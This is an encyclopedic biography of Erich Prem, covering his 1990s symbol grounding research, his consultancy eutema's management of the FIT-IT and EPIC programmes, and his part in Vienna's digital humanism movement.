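# Erich Prem: AI researcher, philosopher and founder of eutema

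## Training in Vienna and AI research at OFAI, to 2003

Erich Prem is an Austrian computer scientist and philosopher who works in Vienna. In the 1990s he did research on neural networks and robots at the Austrian Research Institute for Artificial Intelligence (OFAI), mostly on how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning that does not come from the people who use it. In 2001 he founded eutema, a consultancy for research and technology strategy. He later became a leading figure in digital humanism, a movement that began in Vienna and aims to shape digital technology around human dignity, human rights and democracy. He also returned to university philosophy to write about the ethics of AI.

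### Education

Prem earned a doctorate in computer science at TU Wien, Vienna's technical university, where he had completed his master's degree, according to TU Wien's speaker profile, *Erich Prem*. He also holds a doctorate in epistemology, the theory of knowledge, from the University of Vienna. That university's staff page, *Erich Prem*, lists both doctorates without dates or thesis titles.

Prem's *Dynamic Symbol Grounding, State Construction and the Problem of Teleology* (1995) cites his 1994 TU Wien thesis, *Symbol Grounding: Die Bedeutung der Verankerung von Symbolen in reichhaltiger sensorischer Erfahrung mittels neuronaler Netzwerke*. The subtitle translates roughly as "the importance of anchoring symbols in rich sensory experience by means of neural networks", though *Bedeutung* can also mean "meaning".

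Both universities' pages also list a period as a guest researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). TU Wien's summer school profile, *Erich Prem*, lists the MIT AI Lab, and biographical notes date the stay to 1995. The subjects of such pages usually supply the information themselves, so Prem's own account is probably the only source for the MIT stay.

### The dispute over symbols

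Erich Prem's earliest papers listed in dblp, a computer science bibliography, date from 1991 and 1992. Both concern neural networks. The 1992 paper is about programming such networks with symbolic knowledge, and so combines the neural and symbolic approaches to AI.

Symbolic AI applies explicit rules to symbols that a programmer has chosen. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) describes these symbols as arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer. The system combines them by rules that depend only on their shape, and a reader can interpret the whole arrangement systematically as being about something. A neural network consists of simple units with positive and negative connections between them, and it learns from examples by adjusting the strength of those connections, without such explicit rules. Harnad thought that symbol systems did better at logic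 and language, and networks at perception and movement, though neither had got much past toy problems.

Symbolic AI also had a handicap, in Harnad's view, which he illustrated with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. Searle imagines himself in a room, answering questions in Chinese by following rules for matching shapes. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand them. A computer running the same rules would understand no more than he does, and its symbols would have meaning only for the people outside. Harnad added the example of someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads endlessly to more unknown characters. The symbol grounding problem is how to connect a system's symbols to something other than further symbols.

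Harnad's answer was a hybrid system. It would first form "iconic" representations, which are analogue copies of its sensory input. These are enough to tell two horses apart. To recognise something as a horse, the system must reduce the copies to the features that distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with, and Harnad proposed neural networks for this step. The system then attaches the name "horse" to the resulting category and can build further symbols from names already connected to perception.

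In 1993 Prem and his OFAI colleague Georg Dorffner organised a symposium on the symbol grounding problem at the Cognitive Science Society's annual conference in Boulder, Colorado. *Grounding, Situatedness, and Meaning* (Dorffner, Prem and colleagues, 1993) sets out the programme, which shows how little the field agreed on. David Touretzky thought the interesting question was how a mind builds complex concepts out of symbols, and that tying symbols to perception had little to do with it. Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater held that grounding researchers could learn more from philosophical theories of meaning than they could contribute to them. The linguist George Lakoff wanted grounded concepts without symbols. Rodney Brooks of the MIT AI Lab, who also contributed the paper *The Engineering of Physical Grounding* (1993) to the proceedings, proposed building physically grounded systems and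 seeing how much further they got than symbolic ones.

### The robot that fetches glasses

The organisers, Dorffner and Prem, contributed *Connectionism, Symbol Grounding, and Autonomous Agents* (1993), a position paper with no experiment. They distinguish concepts, the mental states that result from sorting experience into categories, from symbols, the signs an agent uses to refer to its concepts. Grounding concerns the pathways between an agent's concepts and the parts with which it senses and acts, as well as the history that formed those pathways.

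Dorffner and Prem had to answer two objections. The first was that anyone can attach a camera and an arm to a classical symbol system and call it grounded. The second came from Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, who had told them privately that if you copied every mental state of one agent into another, the copy would work and you could forget about its history. They accepted both points, but replied that copying only the symbols and the way the agent uses them would lose some or all of what the symbols do. The copy would also need the original's sensors and every connection from sensors to concepts, with all the learned weights. Nobody knew how to build those connections by hand, except largely by trial and error, so the practical course was to let the agent develop them through its own sensing and acting. They said explicitly that this was advice about design and did not prove anything impossible.

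Dorffner and Prem recommend "radical" connectionism, Dorffner's name for taking the self-organisation of neural networks as far as possible. Well-known networks of the 1980s learned, but their builders still designed the input and output codes by hand. Dorffner and Prem would allow only raw sensor signals as input and only motor signals as output, which keeps out the designer's own picture of the world. Some wiring must exist beforehand, as evolution supplies it in animals. In a footnote they concede that finding the right wiring might be harder in practice than designing the agent's knowledge directly, a significant concession because their case for the method is a practical one.

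Their example, which they credit to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, is a robot that finds and fetches things in an apartment. Its owner would like to say "glasses", or type "gls", and have the robot bring them. The robot would form its concept of the glasses by failing to pick them up, breaking them, and telling them apart from the owner's sunglasses. The owner would attach a word to the concept only after the robot had formed it. The robot would learn labels for places in the same way, and the roboticist Maja Mataric had already achieved some success with that part.

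Such words would also help people understand the robot. Suppose it keeps bumping into the kitchen table and cannot find its way out of the room. Its owner asks where it is, and it answers with its symbol for the bathroom. The owner can now tell that the robot is steering for a door that is not there, because the sensor readings in the two rooms are probably alike. An engineer could not have learned this from the network's connection weights, which keep changing and do not correspond to things in the room.

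To decide whether the robot *means* bathroom, Dorffner and Prem relied on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, in which no fact inside a speaker guarantees what a word means, and outward use is the only test. They concluded that if the robot uses our words correctly, we have to say that it means what we mean. They also held that concepts acquired in this way are the system's own and no longer get their meaning from a designer, but two years later Prem was making much weaker claims.

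### The 1995 experiment

By January 1995 Prem had come to see symbol grounding as the automatic construction of models. A scientist who models a natural system measures it, encodes the measurements as symbols, draws inferences from them and interprets the results as predictions. A grounding system does the first part of this when it turns sensor data into labels. If it could also learn which label follows which, it would have a small predictive model of its surroundings. Prem built a network to show that this was possible.

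The design draws on Kant's transcendental logic, the inquiry into what allows concepts to refer to objects at all. Prem saw a likeness between this inquiry and grounding, and he built three logical principles into the machine. Sameness corresponds to the persistence of an object over time, which the model treats as a state. Separation corresponds to the step from one state to the next, and the law of the excluded middle corresponds to a rule that only one state is active at any moment.

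Prem used no more than five pictures, each only 5×5 pixels. He distorted them by up to 25% and presented them to the network in a fixed cycle, each for three time steps.

1. The input units fed part of their activity back to themselves, with weights between 0.0 and 0.7, so that traces of earlier pictures lingered. In the simplest, linear case a unit with weight 0.7 still holds about a third of a signal three steps later (0.7³ ≈ 0.34).
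2. A Kohonen map, a kind of self-organising network, sorted the result. In such a map the unit whose weights lie closest to the input wins, and training moves that unit and its neighbours closer still. Noisy versions of one picture end up in one region of the map, without a teacher.
3. A layer of symbol units named the regions. A human supervisor chose which unit should stand for which region, and the connection between the two grew stronger whenever both were active. The symbol units also inhibited each other, which kept one active at a time and suppressed flickers due to noise.
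4. Further connections among the symbol units recorded their order. A connection grew only if the first unit had been active above a threshold and the other passed its threshold in the very next time step. All these weights shrank slightly at every step, so that mistaken links faded.

With five different pictures the network learned the labels and the order easily. Prem then tried a cycle of six positions in which the third and the sixth showed the same picture. Because of the lingering traces, the map could tell the two apart by what had come before them. The network learned these transition weights:

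| Transition | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 | 6→1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.85 |

The order is right, and the three weaker links all lead into or out of the repeated picture. When Prem gave both occurrences the label 3, the network recognised the picture more easily, but the model became ambiguous because state 3 now led both to 4 and back to 1. The teacher had used too few states, a mistake a person can also make when drawing a state diagram by hand.

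Prem then changed the source of the categories. He trained another network to output 01 at the first occurrence of the repeated picture, 10 at the second, and 00 for anything else. He used backpropagation, a method that adjusts connections step by step to reduce the error in the output. The Kohonen map now received the activity of this network's hidden layer, the units between input and output, and the symbol layer had to attach the same labels as before.

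The system could label the network's outputs correctly but failed to do so for the pictures. Prem's explanation is that a hidden layer trained this way represents the task more than the input. Four of the five pictures called for the same answer, 00, so the training did nothing to preserve the differences between them. He exempts networks that learn to reproduce their input, because their task and input coincide. For other networks, he concludes that a designer can ground only symbols that fit the network's goal, and can hardly ground any without knowing that goal. This is the "problem of teleology" in the paper's title.

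Prem writes that the effect will always occur when training works by reducing error, but his own finding is weaker. The labels failed when he forced the map to use a small set of categories, and some of them survived when he did not. He gives no recognition rates or number of runs, and he disclaims any practical merit for the design. The general rule therefore rests mainly on his argument about what error reduction preserves, which is a good argument but only supports a tendency. The argument also suggests that a robot that learns by pursuing its own tasks may sort the world in ways its owner has no words for, which makes somewhat more concrete a 1993 warning by Dorffner and Prem that a machine's concepts need not mirror ours.

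Prem concluded that correlating labels with sensor data does not solve Searle's problem. That problem concerns intentionality, the capacity of a mind to have thoughts about things, and Prem accepted that intentionality is bound up with consciousness, which such correlations do not produce. He also doubted that grounding could do much for the theory of natural language, because a correlation between word and object is a very primitive notion of meaning. He still saw practical value in the kitchen example, since a robot that explores unknown territory and reports on it in labels that people understand would be useful whether or not the robot understands them.

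### Embodied AI and the robots of 2003

In the 1995 network, a person had chosen the labels and set the thresholds that decided when a picture counted as safely recognised. Prem's next papers examined this kind of dependence on human decisions in embodied AI, the study of intelligence in systems that sense and act in a physical environment. In *Epistemic Autonomy in Models of Living Systems*, Prem (1997) defines epistemic autonomy as a system's ability to decide for itself whether its measurements are valid. This question arises for a robot, whose sensors can give misleading readings, but not for a computer simulation of an animal, whose data the programmer stipulates. Usually the robot's designer has decided in advance which readings to trust.

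Prem called this a difficult problem and did not claim to have solved it. He proposed learning from ethology, the study of animal behaviour, which had grown out of recasting old questions about knowledge in biological terms and had already helped engineers design control systems for robots. One consequence was that descriptions of machines had to include purpose again, which fits his 1995 findings about goals. In a related paper on embodied AI, he also warned against misleading assumptions about how spatial characteristics could ground cognition. dblp lists two pieces from 1997 on the epistemology of embodied AI in the journal *Cybernetics and Systems*.

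Prem was still publishing on robots in 2003, two years after he founded eutema. In *Requirements for getting a robot to grow-up*, Ross, Hart, Prem and four colleagues (2003) observed that most robot learning starts from a task somebody has specified. They asked what it would take for a robot to grow up through experience of its world, and offered a research agenda rather than a working machine.

Two smaller papers dealt with anchoring, which Coradeschi and Saffiotti (2000), in *Anchoring Symbols to Sensor Data*, had defined as creating and maintaining the link between a symbol and the percepts that refer to the same physical object. Anchoring is a narrower task than grounding, because a system must find the object, track it and find it again after losing it, but no one has to settle what meaning is. Poelz and Prem (2003), in *Concept Acquisition Using Isomap on Sensorimotor Experiences of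 a Mobile Robot*, applied Isomap to data from a real robot. Isomap finds a simple shape in complicated data. It links each data point to its nearest neighbours, measures the distance between any two points along the chain of links, and draws a map in a few dimensions that keeps those distances as well as it can. Sensor readings from similar situations should land close together on the map, where they can serve as candidate concepts. Prem, Hoertnagl and Poelz (2003), in *Anchoring Symbols in Hybrid Autonomous Systems Using Isomap Sequences*, extended the work to sequences.

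Here Isomap replaces the Kohonen map used in 1995, and real sensor data replaces the 25-pixel pictures. Grollman, Jenkins and Wood at Brown University also applied Isomap to robot sensor data in *Discovering Natural Kinds of Robot Sensory Experiences in Unstructured Environments* (2006), and presented the work as an approach to the symbol grounding problem.

### How reviewers placed the work

Taddeo and Floridi made the fullest later assessment of the field in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem*, which reviews fifteen years of proposals. Their strict test requires an agent to develop its own semantics from scratch using only non-semantic resources, with no meaning built in beforehand or supplied from outside. They examined eight strategies, including Harnad's, and found that none passed.

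Taddeo and Floridi do not include Prem's work among the eight, but a footnote cites his three 1995 papers for the "deflationist" view that none of the approaches achieves its semantic goal and that grounding systems are better understood as automatic model builders. Elsewhere they list his 1993 paper with Dorffner as the source of a related "concept grounding problem", which they leave to an earlier survey by Tom Ziemke.

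The footnote is a minor mention, but it places Prem on the side the review supported. Taddeo and Floridi object that even a self-organising network needs built-in biases and someone outside to check whether its categories make sense. Prem's 1995 network had a human supervisor and so would fail their test, but he had never offered it as a solution. The objection is a bigger problem for the 1993 proposal, because Dorffner and Prem wanted to start their agent off with a set of simple needs and drives, which somebody has to choose. Taddeo and Floridi considered the same approach in the work of the cognitive scientist Ron Sun, whose system learned from rewards that a programmer had fixed, and counted it as meaning brought in from outside.

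## Research policy, eutema and university teaching, from 1997

### The behaviour-based firm

Prem began writing about companies while he was still working on robots. In 1997 the journal *Applied Artificial Intelligence* published his 24-page article "The Behavior Based Firm", which dblp lists with the subtitle "Application of Recent AI Concepts to Company Management". The concepts came from behavior-based AI, which Maes (1993) had set out to define four years earlier in *Behavior-Based Artificial Intelligence*.

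The imaginary vehicles of the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg are the simplest form of behaviour-based AI, according to a robotics compendium from Umeå University. One such vehicle is a cart with a light sensor and a motor on each side, with each sensor connected to the motor on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the cart swings towards the lamp. The cart has no memory, map or symbol for "lamp". Rodney Brooks built real robots on related principles. He stacked simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering about, gave each its own path from sensors to motors, and let some override others. The robots had no central planner that consulted a model of the world before they moved.

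In a company, this would mean that the people closest to customers and suppliers act on what they see without waiting for headquarters to revise a plan. Managers would focus on the rules by which one unit gives way to another. A sales team that saw orders fall could cut production at once, and the company would adapt even if nobody had a full picture of the market.

The analogy is sound as advice about speed, since a report that passes through several layers of management is often out of date when it arrives. It is weaker on the question of purpose. A robot's behaviours have no interests of their own, and the designer decides which one prevails. Employees do have interests, and a sales team whose bonus depends on turnover has a reason to describe the market favourably. This objection can be drawn from Prem's own robot papers. In 1995 he had found that a network sorts its input according to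 the task it is trained for, and in 1997 he was asking who decides whether a robot's measurements are valid. Someone in a company must likewise choose the pay scheme, which corresponds to the training task, and the auditor, who judges whether the company's figures are valid.

A company also needs representations. *Elements of a Cognitive Theory of the Firm* (2006), which likewise starts from embodied cognition, counts any coordinated behaviour as an organisation but distinguishes a firm by its legal identity, which covers property rights, liability and employment. That identity exists largely in written symbols such as contracts and accounts, so a company could drop its five-year plan but not its ledger. Management researchers had also long studied decentralisation by 1997, so robotics could add little to the general case for it, but it could provide working examples of how little central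 knowledge some kinds of coordination need.

### From the Bureau to eutema

Prem's University of Vienna profile lists an MBA in General Management from Donau University but gives no date. By his own account, he headed the information and communication technology (ICT) unit at Vienna's Bureau for International Research and Technology Cooperation from 1999 to 2001. The Bureau advised Austrian researchers and companies on taking part in European research programmes, and his own company would sell the same kind of knowledge.

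He founded that company, eutema, in 2001. According to *eutema Technology Management (Austria)*, a partner profile by Vienna's Centre for Social Innovation (ZSI), eutema began as a research management consultancy for public-sector clients. It later moved towards strategy consulting and technology management, and took on industrial clients and smaller businesses in Austria and Germany. Its projects with the European Commission brought contacts as far away as China and Australia. Such profiles usually repeat what the partner supplies, but public records of two large projects confirm the public-sector work and show how much eutema's work could vary between clients.

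### Running a ministry's funding programme

The Austrian ministry for transport, innovation and technology hired eutema to manage FIT-IT, a programme that paid companies and scientific institutes to do IT research together. The research was meant to lead to new applications within three to eight years. The first theme was embedded systems, the small computers inside cars, medical equipment and household appliances. Well over 90% of all processors were in devices of this kind, according to *FIT-IT Embedded Systems*, a leaflet from Austria's research promotion agency, FFG. In June 2001 the ministry requested 462 million schillings (€33.6 million) for the first three years. The government's research council approved 140 million (about €10 million) for a first phase.

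*FIT–IT Interimsevaluierung* (Zinöcker, Schindler and colleagues, 2005), an evaluation that the ministry commissioned, gives the fullest account of eutema's role. The evaluators concentrated on the first three calls for proposals, surveyed successful and rejected applicants, and interviewed Prem.

eutema advised applicants, offered to look over their drafts, checked that submissions were formally complete, and ran workshops and publicity. It also developed the programme's content and kept it in step with European research programmes. The ministry chose the international experts who judged and ranked the proposals. A separate fund for industrial research, which soon became part of the promotion agency FFG, checked the companies' finances, negotiated contracts and handled the payments. eutema could therefore influence who applied and how good the applications were, but it did not pick the winners.

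Applicants submitted 41 proposals, and 14 received funding. The average grant was €397,693, compared with €146,000 at the industrial fund and €197,000 at the Austrian fund for basic research. Eight of the 13 companies involved were large.

By September 2003 overheads had taken about 30% of the money paid out, compared with FFG's target of 5%. Zinöcker and colleagues attributed this partly to the one-off costs of starting a programme and partly to eutema's services, which went beyond what the industrial fund usually offered. The share later fell to about 10%. Applicants thought highly of the service, including those whose proposals had failed.

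It is less clear whether the programme produced the "radical" innovation it advertised, partly because nobody had defined the word. The companies expected to reach the market after 4.6 years on average. This was within the target range, but only about five months longer than they expected for ordinary projects. Two thirds of them already had prototypes, although few projects had finished, and the evaluators wondered how long-term the research could be. The programme also required companies and scientists to cooperate, but almost all the partners had worked together before.

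Most applicants who were refused a grant dropped their idea or changed it drastically, and most of those who received one said that they would otherwise have done less and started later. This suggests that the money made a difference, though the rejected proposals may have been weaker, and the evaluators had no control group. They suspected that some grants paid for work that would have gone ahead anyway, especially where the scientific partner was also an owner or manager of the company, and proposed excluding such cases.

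Zinöcker and colleagues called eutema's management of the programme committed and highly professional, but asked for better planning and reporting and recommended moving the programme to FFG in the medium term. Austria had set up FFG by federal law in 2004 to bring scattered funding schemes together, so the recommendation had little to do with eutema's performance. Zinöcker and colleagues also set conditions for the move, in effect asking FFG to reproduce what eutema was already doing. FFG would need staff who understood the technology and would have to accept higher overheads than usual.

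In *Evaluierung des Impulsprogramms FIT-IT und der Themeninitiative „IKT der Zukunft“*, Geyer and Good (2018) date FIT-IT to 2002–2011 and evaluate it together with its successor, ICT of the Future.

### Research diplomacy with the Asia-Pacific

eutema led the international consortium for EPIC, a project that began in 2017 with money from Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, EPIC aimed to improve cooperation in ICT between Europe and Australia, New Zealand and Singapore. Opendata, web and dolomites, a website that republishes EU project data, lists eutema as coordinator with a contribution of €447,875. Six partners in the three other countries shared a further €268,625, so eutema received about 63% of the total. One of them, Intersect Australia (2018), told its member universities to expect exchanges of experts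 and a better view of European computing research.

The consortium set out to produce a roadmap, a paper to prepare policy talks, and a handbook on which programmes in the three countries were open to European researchers and on what terms. It did no large research of its own. In 2019 it also held a series of events, including a tour of New Zealand's main cities on AI, data and consumers, and a meeting in Singapore on AI, security and privacy.

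One of its policy briefs, described in CORDIS's *EU-Asia Pacific cooperation in ICT research to create a new roadmap*, advised the EU and Singapore to go beyond sharing satellite data. It recommended that they develop joint uses for the data, for example in transport and air pollution monitoring, and explore marketplaces for such services. Another, on Australia, called for more varied funding for work that joins art, science and digital technology.

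These results are harder to judge than FIT-IT's prototypes and dissertations, because a handbook can be useful even if no one can name a collaboration it caused. The planned assessment also relied on indicators that the project itself monitored, whereas outside evaluators had questioned FIT-IT's applicants.

In February 2020 eutema announced a spin-off, Eutema Research Services GmbH. The parent company later took part in EUDHIT, the European Digital Humanism Initiative. Prem has also frequently evaluated research projects for the European Commission, according to his advisory board profile at the University of Turin.

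### Writing about science and innovation

Two of Prem's later publications deal with questions close to his consulting. The first is a four-page conference paper from 2015, which dblp lists as "ICT and science 2.0: technology-mediated trends and characteristics of new scientific practices". "Science 2.0" was a name for research practices that digital networks had made easier, such as sharing data, publishing openly and involving the public. The European Commission held a consultation on it in 2014 and afterwards preferred the term "open science".

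"Technology-mediated" is more careful than "caused by technology". An online archive makes it easy to share data, but a scientist whose career depends on publishing first still has a reason to withhold it. A funding agency that wants more openness may therefore achieve more by changing what it rewards than by paying for another archive. Open and digital science was also among EPIC's initial themes two years later.

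The other publication is a 2022 book chapter, "A knowledge-based perspective of strategic AI innovation management", listed on Prem's University of Vienna page. In management theory, a knowledge-based view treats what a company's people know and how well the company combines that knowledge as its most important resource. From this standpoint, buying an AI system is not enough, because competitors can buy the same one. The company also needs people who know which decisions are worth improving, records from which the system can learn, and staff who notice when the output is wrong. Much of that knowledge is unwritten, so a manager may discover what is missing only after a project has failed.

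The view is a limited guide to strategy, because a company can know exactly what to build and still lack the capital or the customers for it. But it is an interesting perspective for Prem, who wrote "The Behavior Based Firm", because behaviour-based AI had tried to use as little stored knowledge as possible.

### Teaching

Prem has taught at both of Vienna's large universities alongside the consultancy. The start and end years below come from biographical notes, except for the 2024 course, which the University of Vienna lists.

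| Institution | Subject | Years |
|---|---|---|
| University of Vienna | Cognitive science | 2006–2011 |
| TU Wien | Innovation, later digital humanism | From 2012 |
| University of Vienna | Data ethics and legal issues | Summer 2024 |

He lectured at TU Wien's Informatics Innovation Center, which teaches computer science students about innovation. In 2014 he, Birgit Hofreiter and the computer scientist Hannes Werthner wrote a paper on the centre's design and first experiences. He and Werthner later edited books on digital humanism together.

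In November 2026, TU Wien's staff page listed Prem as an external lecturer in its Information Systems Engineering unit, though some biographical notes call him a researcher there. In Austria, external lecturers have contracts to teach particular courses, and the title does not imply a research position. TU Wien's 2023 summer school profile likewise places only his teaching at TU Wien and his research at the University of Vienna, whose philosophy department he joined as a postdoctoral researcher in 2021.

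## The Vienna Digital Humanism Initiative, 2019 to 2026

### The manifesto

Vienna's version of digital humanism began with an international conference at TU Wien, which led to the Digital Humanism Initiative's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism*, dated May 2019. Its first listed author is Hannes Werthner, a computer scientist at TU Wien, followed by Edward A. Lee of the University of California, Berkeley. The name was older, as Prem acknowledges in *Principles of digital humanism* (2024). The scholar Milad Doueihi had used its French equivalent in a 2011 book, and Vienna's Museum of Applied Arts had used the name for an exhibition in 2017.

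Prem was not one of the manifesto's authors. He later said there were 31, but the web page lists 32 names, two of them on the same line.

The Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism begins with a warning from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, that "the system is failing". It cites monopolies, extremism on social media, surveillance and the loss of privacy. It also argues that technology develops through the choices of the people who build it, not by itself. These choices carry values and economic interests into software, where users cannot see them. Other choices are therefore possible, in law as well as in design.

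Five of the manifesto's eleven principles concern law and the design of technology. Four of them call for technology that promotes democracy and inclusion, protection for privacy and free speech, rules that make software fair and accountable, and action by regulators against technology monopolies. The fifth, and strictest, says that a person must make and answer for any decision that could affect human rights, and that software may only assist. This would be hard to enforce, because an official who approves whatever the program recommends still formally complies.

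The other six principles are about science, professional responsibility and education. Most of the authors worked at universities and could act on these themselves, and much of the movement's visible progress has been in these areas. TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism* lists master's lectures from 2019, a lecture series from 2020, and a UNESCO Chair from 2023, which Peter Knees holds with Julia Neidhardt as co-chair. In 2024 TU Wien opened a doctoral college with the University of Vienna and the Vienna University of Economics and Business. The Digital Humanism Initiative's *News, Events, and Highlights* lists a summer school every year since 2022 and a further one in Kigali, Rwanda, in July 2025. Prem taught at the schools of 2023 and 2026.

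More than a thousand people and organisations have signed the manifesto, and politicians took up the subject quickly. As Prem notes, Austria's coalition agreement of 2020 mentioned digital humanism, and in June 2021 the foreign ministers of Austria, the Czech Republic and Slovakia signed a declaration on it. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund, with which two of the manifesto's authors were affiliated, opened its first call for research on the subject that year.

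### Prem's part

The Digital Humanism Initiative's *Committee* page lists Prem, with eutema as his affiliation, as one of 38 steering committee members. He is not on the eight-person management team at TU Wien, which includes Werthner, Knees and Neidhardt. He contributed mainly through publications and, later, conferences.

| Publication | Appeared | Editors or authors |
|---|---|---|
| *Perspectives on Digital Humanism* | 2021 | Werthner, Prem, Lee, Ghezzi |
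| *Research, innovation, and education roadmap for digital humanism* | 2022 | Prem, Hardman, Werthner, Timmers |
| *Introduction to Digital Humanism* | 2023 | Werthner, Ghezzi, Kramer, Nida-Rümelin, Nuseibeh, Prem, Stanger |

The order of names gives some idea of who did what. *Perspectives* is a collection of essays from computer science, law and the humanities, and Prem is listed second among its editors, out of alphabetical order. He is the first author of the roadmap. The textbook lists its editors alphabetically after Werthner, so Prem's position there means little. He wrote its chapter on ethical AI and, with Brigitte Krenn, one on how platforms use algorithms to moderate content. By October 2024 the Initiative had counted more than a million downloads of its books.

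The roadmap resembled one that the EPIC project at Prem's company, eutema, had planned for cooperation with the Asia-Pacific. The Initiative held a workshop on the roadmap in March 2022. Prem's 2024 paper cites the roadmap to support a research agenda that runs from basic questions, such as what privacy and digital power are, to new tools that would let people control recommender systems, the programs that choose what they see online.

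Prem also chairs the Association for the Promotion of Digital Humanism, as APA-OTS's *AVISO* (2026), a press notice from the City of Vienna, confirms. Biographical notes also call him a co-founder, but that claim goes back to the Association's own website. The Association probably dates from about 2021, since *Ideen und Forderungen für das Regierungsprogramm 2025-2029* (2024), a list of demands to Austria's next government, mentions what seems to be the same body as having been active for three years.

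### Five principles

Digital humanism still had no agreed definition when Prem wrote his 2024 paper. He drew on the manifesto, the books, the roadmap and the Initiative's lectures and debates, and described himself as a participant trying to be objective. He did not survey the movement's members, so the five principles are his own summary of what they have in common.

1. Digital technologies change people and society, and these changes in turn influence the next technologies. Prem calls this co-evolution and warns that innovation is not automatically progress. His examples range from shifts of power that nobody voted on to increasing short-sightedness among young people.
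2. Technology must protect people and the environment. Prem treats privacy as part of human dignity, so people cannot simply sign it away by contract. On this view, an app that offers a discount in return for personal data is trying to buy something that is not for sale.
3. Technology should strengthen democracy and society. Prem takes up Philipp Staab's idea that companies such as Amazon and Apple own markets, which is different from monopolising a product. They decide who may sell and on what terms, and they take a commission. Competition law that looks for distorted prices can miss this kind of power.
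4. People can shape technology. Lee had argued that nobody fully controls its development. Prem agrees, but points out that people do not fully control nature either and still farm and breed animals.
5. Machines are not people. Prem rejects transhumanism, which aims to improve human beings by technical means, and also the expectation that a superintelligent AI will make them obsolete. He asks by what measure such changes could count as progress, if not a human one.

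The fourth principle matters most, because the two demands before it would be pointless if people could not influence how technology develops. The comparison with farming only partly supports this principle. A farmer can decide what to plant without asking the neighbours, but a country that restricts a technology cannot stop its rivals from developing it. Prem sees the need for international cooperation but does not explain how to get competing governments to cooperate.

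### Society at the user interface

Prem claims that "society disappears at the interface". Many companies design their systems around the individual user because that user's activity earns them money. Even designers of social networks concentrate on how the system and one person interact. They leave out the effects on everyone else, which are difficult to bring back in later.

A holiday-rental app is a good illustration, though not one of Prem's. The app gives guests and hosts an interface where they can rate each other, but it has none for the neighbours, whose rents may rise.

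The claim goes too far if it is about interfaces themselves. Wikipedia articles have discussion pages where editors argue over the text, so designers can make a community visible on screen. But the example also fits Prem's fourth principle, because it suggests that the problem comes from business models, which people can change.

### Twenty topics in one programme

Prem also argues that privacy, monopoly, automation and democracy need to be addressed together because they are causally linked. In his account, cheap and efficient hardware made online platforms possible. The platforms collected personal data on a huge scale, and companies used it to build models that predict what people will do. These models were used for marketing and control, and helped a few firms become very powerful. Those firms' control over communication is now a problem for democracy. Prem thinks better privacy technology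 is valuable but on its own leaves their power in place.

The chain shows that the problems are connected, but not that one movement has to deal with all of them, since specialists could break the chain by stopping the collection of data. A better argument for a single movement is that a remedy for one problem can make another worse. A privacy rule that stops a large platform from sharing data with smaller rivals may protect users but also strengthen the platform's monopoly. Somebody has to weigh the two effects, and a privacy specialist may not even notice the second.

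Still, the programme's breadth makes it less useful as a guide to action. Prem's overview of the field covers 20 topics, from human identity to geopolitics, without ranking them. Encrypted messaging, for example, protects privacy but makes it harder to find illegal content, which he counts among the threats to democracy. A minister deciding on encryption would find good reasons for both sides in the five principles, but no way to choose between them.

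Prem concedes part of this. He calls the movement's response "not yet fully convincing", especially because it lacks proposals for alternative technologies, and he accepts that developers cannot use it directly as a guideline. He also noticed that companies were reinterpreting digital humanism, favouring inclusivity and human-centred interfaces over limits to their own power. A long list of topics makes this selection easy, and a company that improves only its interface may be working at the point where, by Prem's account, society disappears.

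### The objection to humanism

Critics of humanism have long complained that its idea of "the human" was really an educated white European man, whose values colonial powers imposed on everyone else. Another complaint, which Prem associates with Michel Foucault among others, is that humanists disregard animals and the environment.

In his reply, Prem notes that traditional humanists looked for the essence of human beings in features such as reason or language, and that this kind of definition can be used against people who seem to lack those features. He prefers the Latin idea of *humanitas*, in the sense of kindness, and asks how developers should care for the people and societies their systems affect. He wants them to include other cultures and feminist positions when they set their goals, and sometimes to accept limits on a technology for cultural reasons. He also points to the movement's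 growing interest in the environmental effects of computing. On these grounds he classes digital humanism as a "critical post-humanism", by which he means a position that developed in response to criticisms of humanism.

Care is a good answer to the charge of exclusion because nobody has to pass a test to deserve it. Whether the movement lives up to this depends on who takes part. Everyone who wrote the manifesto gave an affiliation in Europe or the United States. The steering committee now has one member at a South African institution and one in Rwanda, a small improvement for a group of 38.

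The reply is weaker on nature. Prem wants technology to keep "our environment liveable", which protects nature as a place for people to live. He does not return to animals after mentioning them in the objection.

The label is also doubtful because philosophers associated with critical post-humanism, such as Rosi Braidotti, usually question any sharp line between humans and everything else, whereas Prem defends one in his fifth principle. Care cannot be what distinguishes humans from machines, because people can also become attached to robots and look after them. Prem admits that separating humans clearly from machines remains a challenge, especially since computer science models both as computation. He had argued against one such distinction himself in 1993, when he and Dorffner concluded that a robot which uses our words correctly means what we mean. His reply is still humanist, though it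 makes digital humanism more inclusive than the humanism its critics attacked.

### EUDHIT and the conferences

EUDHIT, the European Digital Humanism Initiative, aims to provide the practical guidance that Prem had found missing. It runs from May 2025 to October 2027, according to KInIT, a participating Slovak research institute. According to its CORDIS entry, the project plans to provide frameworks, standards and tools for companies, help for policymakers, and guidance for investors. It also plans to bring experts together in interdisciplinary groups to work on open questions, and to develop indicators to measure progress.

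The EU pays for EUDHIT through a coordination and support action, a type of grant for work such as networking, training and policy advice. It asked for a project on digital humanism by name in its 2023–24 work programme, and Prem's 2024 paper mentions this as a sign of the movement's influence. According to DevelopmentAid's *Digital Humanism*, the topic had a budget of €1.5 million and drew 23 proposals, of which the EU accepted one. EUDHIT belongs to the same call and is almost certainly the accepted proposal, so its grant is unlikely to exceed €1.5 million.

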